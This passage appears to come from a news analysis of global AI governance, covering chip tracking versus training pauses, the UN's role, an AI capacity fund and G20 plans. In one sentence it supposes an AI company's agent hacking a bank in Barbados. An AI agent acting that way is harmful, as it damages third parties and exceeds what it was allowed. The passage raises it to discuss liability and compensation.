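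Waiting would also make monitoring harder, Scher and colleagues argue, as more companies become able to make chips and training needs fewer of them. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. These estimates are a stronger argument for an early agreement on tracking chips than for an immediate ban on training, because tracking would give up fewer benefits and still allow a limit later.

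### Why involve the whole UN?

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because every country has a seat. He said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Mottley says small states often have no say in rules that affect them. When she was asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could prevent some such attacks, but it might not cover compensation for the victims.

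Broad membership also helps counter misuse, since attackers can operate from anywhere. A warning from Paris or Washington helps little in countries where nobody can act on it, and Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 computer emergency response teams while low-income countries have six.

According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI expertise, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, the proposed fund would not tie payments to specific limits. Money for computers and training could help countries test AI in their own languages without giving them a reason to accept restrictions.

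Large forums are slow when governments disagree. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the Bridgetown call, and Gill and Renata Dwan have noted that neither country backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. A framework adopted by all the other UN members could improve reporting and preparation, but it would not slow a race between those two countries.

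Støre would use the G7 and G20 for more focused discussions alongside the UN. Burnham plans to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and many of the middle powers, but not Barbados.
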